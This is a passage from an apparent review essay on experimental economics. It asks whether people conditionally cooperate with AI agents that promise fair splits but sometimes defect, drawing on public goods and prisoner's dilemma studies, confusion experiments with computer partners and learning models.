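# Whether people conditionally cooperate with AI agents that promise fairness but sometimes defect

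## The question, the games and the terms

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to contribute to a shared project when others contribute and to hold back when they do not. Economists study it with games that people play for real money. For most of the field's history all the players were people, but some experiments now include AI agents, which are programs that send messages and choose their own actions. It is an open question whether people cooperate conditionally with these agents as they do with other people, and the question is harder to answer when an agent makes promises and sometimes breaks them.

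Suppose a person and an AI agent do a series of small jobs together and share the proceeds. Before each job the agent writes, "I will split this fairly." It hands over half after nine of the first ten jobs but keeps nearly everything after the other. Before the eleventh job it sends the same message, and the person has to decide how much effort to put in without knowing whether the agent will keep its promise. Someone who repays good conduct with good conduct may still put in effort, since the agent has mostly been fair. Someone who hates broken promises may give the one bad job more weight than the nine good ones, and someone who feels no obligation to software may just take as much as they can.

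The example is stylised, but a real agent has come close to it. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had people interact with a "fair agent", a language model instructed to balance its own interest and the joint interest, with slightly more weight on its own. Its record was similar to the one in the example. An agent's promise-breaking rate is the share of its stated commitments to cooperate that end in defection, which is one in ten in the example.

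### The public goods game

In a public goods game each member of a group keeps money or puts it in a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, whatever each of them put in. A common version has four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, use these numbers. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, use the same game and write the earnings of player *i*, who contributes $g_i$, as

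$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j .$$

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member, including the giver, gets back from one token in the pot. It is the multiplier divided by the number of players, 1.6/4.

A player who puts in one token therefore loses 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each, 1.2 in all, so the group gains 0.6 overall. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps their original 20. But if one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. If only one player gives everything and the others give nothing, the giver ends with 8.

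A player who gives all 20 tokens always ends up with 12 fewer than if they had given none (32 against 44 if the others give everything, or 8 against 20 if the others give nothing). Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player the most whatever the others do. But if all four players follow it, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had given everything. The dilemma exists only when the marginal per capita return is between a quarter and one. Below a quarter, contributing reduces the group's total earnings, and above one, even a selfish player would contribute everything.

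Free riders contribute nothing, whatever others do. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more, or when they expect others to. Someone who always gives 10 tokens is generous, but is not a conditional cooperator. Fischbacher and colleagues distinguish free riders from conditional cooperators using the strategy method, in which each player states in advance how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution of the others.

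### The prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments with talking AI agents use a smaller game. In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, take the following payoffs from an earlier experiment between people:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
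|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 for you, 30 for partner | 0 for you, 37 for partner |
| **You defect** | 37 for you, 0 for partner | 17 for you, 17 for partner |

Defecting earns a player 7 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 17 more if the partner defects. The pair earns the most when both cooperate, with 60 points in total, compared with 37 when one defects and 34 when both do. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, concentrate on dilemmas with this property and say that researchers' knowledge of how payoffs affect cooperation is incomplete. This is a reason for care when comparing cooperation rates across studies with different payoffs, such as those of Wang and colleagues (80, 70, 40 and 10) and Anwar and Georgalos (37, 30, 17 and 0).

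The two games also differ in how strongly their results can support conditional cooperation. In the public goods game, a given contribution reduces the giver's own payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so a person whose contributions rise with theirs must care about what they do. In this prisoner's dilemma, a person who cooperates gives up 7 points to give the partner 30 if the partner cooperates, but gives up 17 to give the partner 20 if the partner defects. Suppose a person values each of the partner's points at half a point of their own, whatever the partner does. They would cooperate with a cooperator, giving up 7 points for a gain they value at 15, but not with a defector, where they would give up 17 for a gain they value at 10. Their behaviour looks conditional although their goodwill is constant. Greater cooperation with cooperative agents in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore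 weaker evidence of conditional cooperation than a rising schedule in a public goods game.

### One round, many rounds, and strangers

If "split fairly" means "cooperate", a person playing a single round with the agent that keeps its word nine times in ten earns 27 points on average by cooperating (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0) and 35 by defecting (0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 17). These figures are illustrative, but in one-shot play, where the players meet once and know it, defecting earns more however reliable the partner is. Even against a perfectly reliable agent, it would earn 7 points more.

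Repeated play changes this because a partner can respond. In the experiment of Anwar and Georgalos each match goes on after every round with probability 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. Suppose both players follow "grim trigger": cooperate until the other defects, then defect for the rest of the match. Staying with cooperation brings 30 points a round, 150 in expectation. Defecting at once brings 37 and then 17 a round, 105 in expectation. Writing δ for the probability of another round, cooperation holds up if

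$$\frac{30}{1-\delta} \ge 37 + \frac{17\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out at δ ≥ 7/20, or 0.35. Above that threshold two entirely selfish players can sustain cooperation. They can also get stuck in mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium (neither gains by changing course alone) at any δ. Which of the two they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

Tolerating a broken promise can then be self-interest. A lenient strategy is a rule for repeated play that does not punish a single defection. Suppose the agent keeps its word nine times in ten as long as the person cooperates, but defects for good once the person defects. Over five expected rounds, a lenient person earns 135 points (5 × 27). A person who defects from the start earns 103: 35 in the first round, while the agent is still mostly cooperating, and 17 in each of the other four. If the agent never retaliates, constant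 defection earns 175. These numbers are again only an illustration, but they mean that forgiveness in a long match is poor evidence of goodwill, and that the person's best strategy depends on how the agent reacts to being cheated.

Experimenters who want to exclude such calculations have people play only once or give them a new partner each round, which is called stranger matching. People build a reputation by giving something up now so that somebody who remembers it will reward them later. If a partner will never return and cannot tell anyone else what happened, nobody can reward them. Fischbacher and colleagues had each person play only once for this reason, and wrote that a rising contribution schedule "cannot be due to reputation formation". Wang and colleagues gave their participants ten rounds, told them that every partner was new, and made sure that no pair met twice. That last precaution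 matters because, if experimenters merely reshuffle a small pool, the same two people may meet again, or one person's defection may lead others to defect until someone defects against the person who started it.

With an AI partner, a "stranger" is a fresh copy of the program with no memory of earlier play. Anwar and Georgalos reset theirs at the start of each match and did not tell it how many matches there were. This completely removes the person's reputation, since no copy has a record of what the person did to the last one, but the agent's reputation remains. Somebody who has met nine copies of one model has learned something about the tenth, which is less true of somebody who has met nine human strangers. In the opening example, the person could still use the agent's record after a reset, but the agent would no longer have the person's.

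### What a promise is worth

The promise "I will split this fairly" is cheap talk, a message that is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still matter, because people act on what they hear and their actions affect payoffs. Whether a listener should believe the message depends on the speaker's incentives. In one of their examples, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and a candidate knows her own ability. The firm can believe her if she would be miserable in the wrong job, since she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says.

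A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma resembles the second case. The agent gains if the person believes it, whether it means to cooperate (30 points instead of 0) or to defect (37 instead of 17). It would send the message either way, so a person who assumes that the agent is out for its own points should learn nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, but they think people seldom do so. A listener starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them believed.

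Messages can have more effect in repeated play, because cooperation and mutual defection are both stable and a promise can help two players settle on the better one. According to Anwar and Georgalos, this works with an AI partner only if its stated intentions are informative about its later behaviour and the person treats them as credible. An agent that breaks one promise in ten still meets the first condition fairly well, but whether it meets the second depends on how people judge it.

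### The machine penalty

People may also care whether their partner is a human or a machine, whatever that partner says or does. The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines than with partners they believe to be human. Makovi and colleagues stress belief because, if cooperation falls when a real program joins the game, the program may have played badly, and people would have punished a human who played the same way. They therefore make every group four people and falsely tell the members of some groups that the other three are machines. Any difference in contributions must then come from what the participants were told.

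A machine penalty is a lower level of cooperation with machines than with humans, while conditional cooperation is the degree to which people cooperate more when their partners do. For example, one person might give 10 tokens when human partners average 10 and 16 when they average 16, but give only 6 and 12 when the partners are machines. This person gives machines 4 fewer tokens but still responds fully to increases in their contributions. Another person might treat humans the same way but give machines 13 tokens in both cases. This person shows no penalty on average, but does not respond to how much the machines give. An experiment that reports only average cooperation therefore cannot show whether people cooperate conditionally with machines.

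### Three claims

The opening question contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- People match an AI's deeds, so that they give more to agents that give more.
- People respond to an AI's announcements, so that a promise of fairness changes what they do.
- People tolerate an AI's occasional defections, so that one broken promise does not end their cooperation.

A laboratory finding can predict any of these only if it yields a claim about behaviour towards AI that could turn out false. Makovi and colleagues cite field studies of fishing and forest management to support the external validity of repeated public goods games, but in those settings people deal with other people.

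The claim about deeds is the closest to the original finding. An experimenter can test it by varying what the agent contributes while keeping its messages constant, and by using one-shot games or pairing strangers so that reputation doesn't affect the results. The modest prediction is that people contribute more on average when the agent contributes more. A more demanding prediction is that the same people who give more when human partners give more should do so with machines, and that free riders should give nothing to either. Average contributions could be the same with humans and machines even if different people were cooperating conditionally in each case.

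To test the claim about announcements, an experiment must vary the agent's message and keep its behavior the same. A contribution schedule contains no messages, so it predicts that a promise will have an effect only by changing expectations. The promise leads a person to expect more from the agent, and a conditional cooperator who expects more gives more. This may fail to happen because the person does not believe the promise, or because the person believes it and exploits the agent, since a partner who is sure to cooperate is also the best one to exploit. To tell these cases apart, researchers must ask people what they expect as well as observe what they do.

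The original evidence bears least directly on tolerance, because a schedule records a person's response to one known average in one round, not to a history. Suppose three AI partners each give 20 tokens in nine rounds, then all give nothing in the tenth. A person who matches their long-run average gives 18 tokens next, while one who matches the last round gives 0. Both could have filled in the same schedule, matching the average exactly at every level. Group size matters too. If only one of the three partners had given nothing, the last round's average would have been about 13 tokens, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has no other partners to offset a defection. A broken promise may also hurt more than a defection without a promise, so a proper test needs agents that defect equally often whether or not they have made a promise.

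For all three claims, researchers may want to compare AI partners with human ones. If an experiment finds no significant difference in cooperation between the two, the true difference may be zero, or the sample may have been too small to detect a real one. To support the conclusion that people treat the two alike, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a bound they set beforehand, such as five percentage points.

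## How people match one another in public goods games

A single round does not show whether someone is matching the others or would have given the same amount anyway. If the others averaged 10 tokens, the researcher also needs to know what that person would have given if the average had been 3 or 17. People can claim to be generous when no money depends on their answer, so the strategy method asks the question in a way that can cost them money.

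### The strategy method

Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students in Zurich play the four-player game with 20 tokens each. All of the students first correctly answered ten control questions about how the payoffs work. Each student then made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. One was an "unconditional contribution", a single number of tokens. For the other, the student filled in a table with what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20.

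A throw of a four-sided die then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was taken from her table. The other three gave their unconditional contributions. Suppose those three chose 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the experimenters look up row 6 in the fourth member's table. If she entered 5 there, she contributes 5, which brings the pot to 23 tokens, and each member gets 9.2 back. Any row could end up determining a student's contribution and earnings, so students had reason to fill in every row honestly. A purely selfish student would enter 0 in every row.

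Thirteen of the 44 students filled in that table of zeros. Twenty-two, or half, were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Six more roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, a "hump-shaped" pattern. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. When the researchers asked everyone to fill in the table again with no money at stake, the answers were almost identical.

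### How common matching is

A sample of 44 students in one city is not enough to establish how common each type is. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. They reclassified everyone under one scheme because the studies had not all used the same criteria. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free riding was still frequent. Very few people gave a fixed, positive amount whatever the others did. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the pooled shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders.

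That 2026 paper also reports 58.4% conditional cooperators among 2,938 people in its own data. This is not a close replication, despite the similar percentage, because the paper counts anyone whose first contribution was between a tenth and nine tenths of their money as a conditional cooperator, even someone who always gives half.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) is a better recent test. In it, 2,591 villagers in rural Honduras played ten rounds in anonymous groups of five, for stakes that were large for people living on about two dollars a day. Based on how the villagers played, the researchers classed 48.4% as conditional cooperators and only 8.5% as free riders, while about 40% fitted neither group. These shares are not strictly comparable with the pooled ones because the villagers stayed in the same group throughout,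 so even a selfish player had reason to give early on to keep the others giving. But the study did isolate how people react to what they have just seen. When the rest of the group gave more in one round, a villager gave more in the next, almost token for token.

Larger studies have tested a related question, whether people cooperate more when they expect others to. *Who Cooperates?* covers about 8,500 people in representative samples from four countries. Almost half were conditional cooperators, and raising people's expectations of others increased their own giving. In *Homo cooperans*, Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) studied 101,123 people in 125 countries and found that people underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. Telling them how willing others actually were made them cooperate more.

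That last result, however, comes from a different game than the public goods game. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), two strangers each decide whether to bear a cost, and a climate charity receives a donation only if both do. Even someone who cared about nothing but the climate would cooperate only if they expected their partner to, because otherwise their money would achieve nothing. The worldwide results are therefore better evidence that expectations matter than that people prefer to match one another.

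### Imperfect matching and the decline of giving

Most conditional cooperators do not exactly match what others contribute. Only four of the 22 in the original experiment entered the others' average in every row of their table. Across all 22 tables, 11.9% of entries were above the others' average, so when these students did not match it exactly, they mostly contributed less. Estimates of how many people come close to matching vary with the method. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) puts the share who match almost one for one at 38.8%.

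A small shortfall matters little in a single round, but it can compound over many. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested whether this explains why groups in these experiments often start out giving a fair amount and then give less and less. They had 140 students fill in the contribution table and also play ten ordinary rounds, with new groups of four each time. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the rounds. Before seeing each round's result, the students also estimated what the other three members would give on average, and earned a little extra for a good estimate.

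According to their tables, 55% of these students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Giving started at about 8 tokens. Both giving and expectations of what others would give fell in all six sessions, and people nearly always gave less than they expected from others.

The researchers then worked out how expectations change. A student's new estimate was close to a weighted average of the old estimate and what the others had just done:

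$$b_t = 0.118 + 0.569\,b_{t-1} + 0.415\,\bar g_{t-1},$$

where $b_t$ is what the student expects the others to give on average in round $t$ and $\bar g_{t-1}$ is what they gave on average in the round before. Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 next time. People do learn from a disappointing round, then, but they do not assume that the next will be just as bad.

Either part of this process could cause the decline. People might become more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, or they might hold accurate expectations and give a bit less than they expect others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter separated the two by simulation. When the simulated players matched their expectations exactly and updated them by the formula above, giving stayed level. When the players used the students' real tables, giving fell at close to the observed rate, and expectations fell because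 contributions did. If the players simply expected the last round to repeat itself, giving fell faster than it had in the laboratory, so slow updating had slowed the decline.

The researchers also ran a version in which every player had the same, average table, so there were no pure free riders. Giving still declined, and it followed much the same path for most of the ten rounds. A few selfish people can speed up the collapse of cooperation, but it will also collapse without them in a group of well-meaning people who all give slightly less than they expect from each other.

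Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, attribute the decline in contributions mainly to players who start out confused and learn which choices earn them more, rather than to matching. Contributions also don't decline in every group. In Honduras, groups settled early into high or low contributions and seldom switched. When about 60% of players gave more than average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to finish with high contributions. This is roughly what we would expect if people match one another almost token for token, because a group of exact matchers keeps contributing at the level where it started. But the Honduran villagers, unlike the students in Zurich, also had lasting partners to keep on good terms with.

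### From stated schedules to actual play

The table predicts behavior only if people later do what they wrote in it. Fischbacher and Gächter could check this directly. If a student expected the others to give 8 tokens, row 8 of that student's table was the prediction for what the student would give that round.

The predictions were informative but far from exact. Students whose tables rose more steeply also tended to respond more strongly to their expectations in play, with a correlation of 0.39. A one-token rise in the prediction went with a rise of only 0.24 tokens in actual giving, and a one-token rise in the expectation itself added another 0.67. If the tables had predicted giving perfectly, expectations would have added nothing. Leaving out the tenth of students whose tables followed no recognisable pattern changed these figures to 0.44 and 0.55. The tables also predicted giving better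 in the last five rounds than in the first five.

In practice people were more cooperative than they had said they would be, giving an amount between what their own tables specified and an exact match of what others gave. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students may have given extra to raise everyone's expectations. This could have influenced later rounds because the researchers reshuffled people within sessions of 20 or 24, so a student had a 72% chance of meeting a given other player again, though without recognising them.

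Types also seem fairly stable in smaller games. Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, asked 259 students in Verona how they would respond to a partner's cooperation or defection in an imaginary prisoner's dilemma. At least a week later, the students made the same kind of choice for money. Over 70% stayed in the same category, while some of the others switched from conditional cooperation to free riding. Stated type is therefore a reasonable guide to behavior, but in a study of AI partners it would be safer to observe the same people playing with humans than to rely on a questionnaire alone.

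### Whether one steady giver lifts the group

An AI that nearly always contributes resembles what Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, call a consistent contributor, a person who gives in every round regardless of what the others do. Earlier research gave little reason to think that such a player would get others to cooperate. Weber and Murnighan recount that in two-player prisoner's dilemmas, people who noticed that their partner never retaliated tended to start defecting all the time. Groups might be different, because a consistent contributor can also reassure hesitant members that the others will contribute.

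In one older data set, nine of 35 four-person groups contained at least one consistent contributor. The other members of those groups gave in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, against 1.34 for people in groups without one. But the causation could easily run the other way, because it is easier to keep giving when the people around you give too. A second data set had the same weakness, and its results varied with the marginal per capita return. Where the return was 0.75, people in groups with a consistent contributor gave much more than people in other groups, but where it was 0.30 there was no difference. This is a reason for caution, because the standard game's return of 0.4 is closer to the lower figure.

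So in two further experiments the researchers had a confederate pose as a participant and act as the steady giver, contributing in all 20 rounds. The others chose each round between giving everything and giving nothing. In the first experiment, the real participants gave in 9.50 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with 6.95 in groups without a confederate. In the second, they gave in 12.33 rounds when the confederate was supposedly a PhD student and 9.73 when she was supposedly a part-time secretary, compared with 4.0 in the comparison groups.

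These differences probably overstate the effect. In the first experiment, Weber and Murnighan dropped a comparison group because one member gave in each of the first 18 rounds. The other three members had given in nearly every round, and including the group would raise the comparison average from 6.95 to a little over 8. In the second experiment, steady givers emerged unprompted in five of the nine comparison groups, and the figure of 4.0 comes only from the other four. If every real participant is counted in the group to which they were randomly assigned, the contrast is about 11 rounds against 9. Both recalculations are approximate and use the published averages. With only 13 groups in one experiment and 20 in the other, an effect of that size is encouraging but uncertain.

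Two details are relevant to AI partners. First, people followed the supposed PhD student more than the supposed secretary, although the two behaved identically, so participants' beliefs about a giver changed how much they followed. Second, the confederates never lapsed. The man in the dropped group gave in 18 of 20 rounds, about the same record as the agent in the opening example, but both his lapses came at the very end, when the others had almost no time to react.

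### A worked example with one AI member

The matching rule can be turned into a prediction for a group that includes an AI. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Three people and an AI play the four-player game, and each person gives 0.8 of what the other three members gave on average, the AI included. If the AI gives $a$ tokens every round and the people settle at $x$ tokens each, then a person's three partners are two people giving $x$ and one AI giving $a$, so

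$$x = 0.8 \times \frac{2x + a}{3}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \tfrac{4}{7}\,a .$$

If the AI always gives 20 tokens, the people settle at about 11.4 tokens each. If it gives nothing in one round out of ten, its average falls to 18 and the people's average falls to about 10.3. If a fourth person who follows the same rule as the others replaces the AI, each round's giving is 0.8 of the last, so a group that starts at 10 tokens falls to 1.3 by the tenth round and keeps falling toward zero. The AI prevents this decline because its giving does not depend on what the others give, and a human who gave just as steadily would have the same effect.

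The figure of 0.8 is a simplification, so it is worth checking against the students of Fischbacher and Gächter. Their average table, free riders included, was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 of what the others gave, which is much flatter. Their actual play was steeper. Combining that table with the weights that the researchers estimated for predictions and expectations gives a rule of about −0.24 plus 0.77 of what a person expects. If expectations are correct on average, the three rules lead to these long-run contributions per person:

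| Rule the people follow | AI always gives 20 | AI gives 0 one round in ten | Four people, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of the others' average | 11.4 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Average table | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Approximate actual play | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

The level of giving depends heavily on the rule, but under all three, people give less the more the AI defects. With the 0.8 rule, every additional ten percentage points of defection lowers giving by about 1.1 tokens per person per round. Any amount of defection reduces giving, and the decline is gradual, with no point at which people suddenly stop.

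The rule also predicts that after a single defection by the AI, people who react only to the round they have just seen will each cut their contribution from 11.4 tokens to 6.1 in the next round, then raise it to 8.6, 9.9 and 10.6 as the AI resumes giving. If they revise their expectations as gradually as the Zurich students did, the first drop is only about 2 tokens, but the recovery takes longer and the total loss is about the same. A mild reaction in the round after a defection is therefore weak evidence that people have forgiven it, so an experiment has to follow them for several rounds.

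In this arithmetic, a broken promise counts only as a low contribution. An AI that gives 18 tokens every round has the same average as one that gives 20 tokens for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the people end up giving the same on average to both. The experiments behind the rule cannot show whether real people would respond to both AIs in the same way, because nobody in them had made a promise.

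The arithmetic also counts a token from the AI the same as a token from a person. None of these studies tested that assumption, since their participants took all their partners to be human. Groups with a member labelled as an AI can test it directly. Whether the substitution is reasonable depends on why people match, and a contribution table does not record reasons. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* considers reciprocity, conformity, a dislike of unequal earnings, and confusion as possible causes. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people answer cooperation with cooperation more often when defecting would gain them little or would hurt their partner a lot, and concluded that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait". Different motives often lead to the same contribution with a human partner, but may lead to different contributions with an AI. Someone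 who gives because giving seems normal in the group may follow a program's example, while someone who gives to avoid earning more than their partners may see no reason to care what a program earns.

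## Whether people also match computers, and what that implies

To test whether people match because they care about the other players, economists have one person play the public goods game with computer programs that follow a script. Nobody collects the programs' earnings, so putting a token in the pot still costs the person money but no longer helps another player. Someone who understands the game should give nothing, whether they are selfish or match out of fairness. If people give anyway, the usual explanation is confusion, meaning they have not realised that giving nothing earns them the most.

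### How much people give to computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had 52 students at the University of Arizona play a public goods game. Twenty played ten rounds in all-human groups of four, with 50 tokens each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. The other 32 each played with three computers, which together gave as much in each round as three average members of the human groups had given. Before every decision, the experimenters told these students what the computers would give and reminded them that their own choice could not change it.

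Students gave 52.8% of their tokens in the human groups and 28.6% with the computers. If students in both conditions were equally confused, confusion accounts for 54% of giving in the human groups. Giving to computers fell faster, from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while giving in the human groups fell from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban concluded that people becoming less confused could explain the whole decline in the human groups.

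But the gap between the two conditions, which is supposed to measure goodwill, oddly grows from 16 percentage points to 37. That would mean goodwill more than doubled while people gave less and less. It seems more likely that the conditions differed in something besides the presence of people. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, point out that students with computers knew the others' contributions before they chose, while students in human groups learned them afterwards. Giving in the human groups also declined unusually little.

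In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler (2010) closed these gaps by giving every player a "twin". Suppose Anna plays with Ben, Carla and David. Her twin plays with three programs that repeat what those three gave in each round. The twin sees exactly what Anna sees but knows that the other players are programs. A sealed envelope on each twin's desk contained the programs' choices, so the twin could check afterwards that the experimenters had told the truth.

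Cotten and colleagues report that the 80 students in human groups gave 32.5% of their tokens and their 80 twins gave 16.8%, so confusion again explained an estimated half or so of the giving. The twins were still giving 10% in round 25. Their giving fell mainly because the programs' giving fell, not because they worked out the game. Confused people were apparently treating the others' contributions as a hint about what to do, which looks just like conditional cooperation.

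Cotten and colleagues found the same sensitivity to hints in an experiment in which 53 students made ten one-shot decisions without feedback. Doubling the marginal per capita return from 0.4 to 0.8 raised giving by 4.7 tokens out of 25 with human partners and by 5.0 with programs. A standard model of altruism fitted to the choices implied that students would pay between 4 and 16 cents to raise a program's earnings by a dollar, although the programs earned nothing. Choices can therefore look altruistic even when they benefit no other person.

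### Matching in the contribution table

Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table tests matching more directly. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into the same types when playing with computers as with humans. People who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee that participants understood it.

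That study had 72 participants, and an earlier one had 40. Both had to compare their results with tables that other people had filled in for human partners. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) therefore had 845 people in Lausanne fill in two tables each, one for three human partners and one for three computers. They told participants that the computers would choose at random and required them to click on a statement that they were in a group "with the computer only".

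With human partners, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators and 10% were free riders. With computers, the shares were 69% and 17%. Participants entered an average of 6.8 tokens for humans and 6.0 for computers. Of the people who gave anything to humans, 24% filled in exactly the same table for computers. The order of the two tables made little difference, and most people still matched computers when the researchers had pre-filled every box with a zero.

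Only 7% of participants matched humans and gave nothing to computers, which is what fairness combined with perfect understanding predicts. That figure is harsher than it needs to be, because someone who matched humans fully and computers only halfway counts as a conditional cooperator with both. The averages do not have this problem, and they still leave a small gap:

| Study | Type of decision | Given with humans | Given with computers | Computers relative to humans |
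|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | Ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | Repeated rounds, with twins | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues | Ten one-shot decisions | 35% | 27% | about 75% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | Contribution table | 34% | 30% | 89% |

The ratio is highest for the contribution table, possibly because people who are unsure see a form with 21 boxes, one for each average, and think their answers should differ.

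Confusion alone would not explain why the entries rise, since confused people might write down anything. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors think many participants mistake the game for one in which giving pays if the others give too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who eat well if they go after a stag together, while one who tries alone goes hungry. A selfish person who thought they were in a stag hunt would give more when others gave more.

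Burton-Chellew and Guérin found direct evidence of this mistake. They asked 616 people whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should let their contribution depend on what others contribute, and only 25% correctly answered no. Before playing with humans, 86% of those who later got the question wrong had given something to computers, but so had 69% of those who got it right. After nine rounds of play, 49% of those who got it right still gave something to computers. Either the question misses some kinds of confusion, or people also give to computers for other reasons.

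### Learning from earnings

If people give because they are mistaken, experience should correct them. Payoff-based learning is a simple rule for how this might happen. Players carry on with what they were doing if their earnings go up and reverse course if their earnings go down, as researchers who tested the rule in three versions of the game explained on the science-news site PsyPost. A player can follow this rule without understanding the game or caring about anyone in it.

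The rule works slowly in groups because other people's choices also affect a player's earnings. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, for example, a player who raises their contribution from 5 tokens to 10 loses 3 tokens. But if the other three give 10 more tokens in total in the same round, the player gains 4 from that, ends up 1 token better off, and wrongly concludes that giving more was a good idea.

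Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, turned this into a prediction. They measured a player's influence as the part of the range of possible earnings that the player controls. With $N$ players and a marginal per capita return of $m$ below one, it is

$$i = \frac{1-m}{(1-m) + m(N-1)} .$$

The numerator is the most a player can lose by giving, as a share of their tokens, and $m(N-1)$ is the most they can gain from the others. In the standard game, $i$ is 0.6/1.8, or one third. A larger group or a higher return lowers $i$, so people should learn more slowly.

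Burton-Chellew and West first tested this on people who put virtual money into a "black box" and saw what came out, without knowing that they were in a game. With three players and a return of 0.4, where influence is 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where influence was only 11 or 12%, contributions ended at just over 50%, so people had apparently learned nothing. The researchers then looked at 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants, and contributions again fell faster where players had more influence. These games came from different experiments, so influence may not be the only thing that varied.

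Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the cause more directly by varying what people saw after each of nine rounds. Some groups saw only their own earnings, some only what others had contributed, and some both. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points a round among people who saw only earnings and by 1.9 among those who saw only contributions. Showing people both made the decline 1.5 points a round faster than showing them contributions alone. Anyone who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing their earnings as well should have made no difference.

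Their other claim, that seeing others' contributions has a negligible effect, is less secure. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster among people who saw others' contributions than among people who saw nothing. That difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes differences of up to about 2.2 points, nearly as much as the average decline of 2.4 points across the 237 games. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) also compared the ordinary game with one in which players had limited information. They found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

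### Evidence that some matching is deliberate

Someone who copies others out of confusion should copy them even when copying hurts everybody. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy tested this by changing the payoffs so that giving a moderate amount was in each player's own interest. In one of their games, a player with 20 tokens earns the most by giving 7, whatever the others do. If the others give 2 tokens on average, a player who also gives 2 earns £0.75 less than by giving 7, and each of the other three players earns £2 less.

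Most of the people who matched one for one in the standard game matched when doing so raised the group's total earnings, but gave the amount that was best for themselves when matching would have left everyone worse off. That is hard to do without understanding the game. But these matchers were only about a quarter of the participants, so many of the people other researchers count as conditional cooperators could still be confused.

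If people match because they are confused, telling them how to earn the most should also make them match less. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told 45 of 93 students that giving nothing would earn them the most, and explained why. Of these students, 66.7% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60.4% of those who read the ordinary instructions. But the experiment was small, and could reliably detect only changes of at least 3.8 tokens out of 20 in average contributions. The explanation also did not improve students' answers to the control questions, so it may not have removed much confusion.

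Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, estimated how much each motive contributes. All their players were human and earned money. Each person filled in four contribution tables, and the researchers removed one possible reason for matching at a time:

- In the first table, the average came from the group members' own choices, so any motive could play a part.
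- In the second, the members' contributions were copies of what people outside the group had chosen, so they revealed nothing about the members' intentions and gave no reason for reciprocity.
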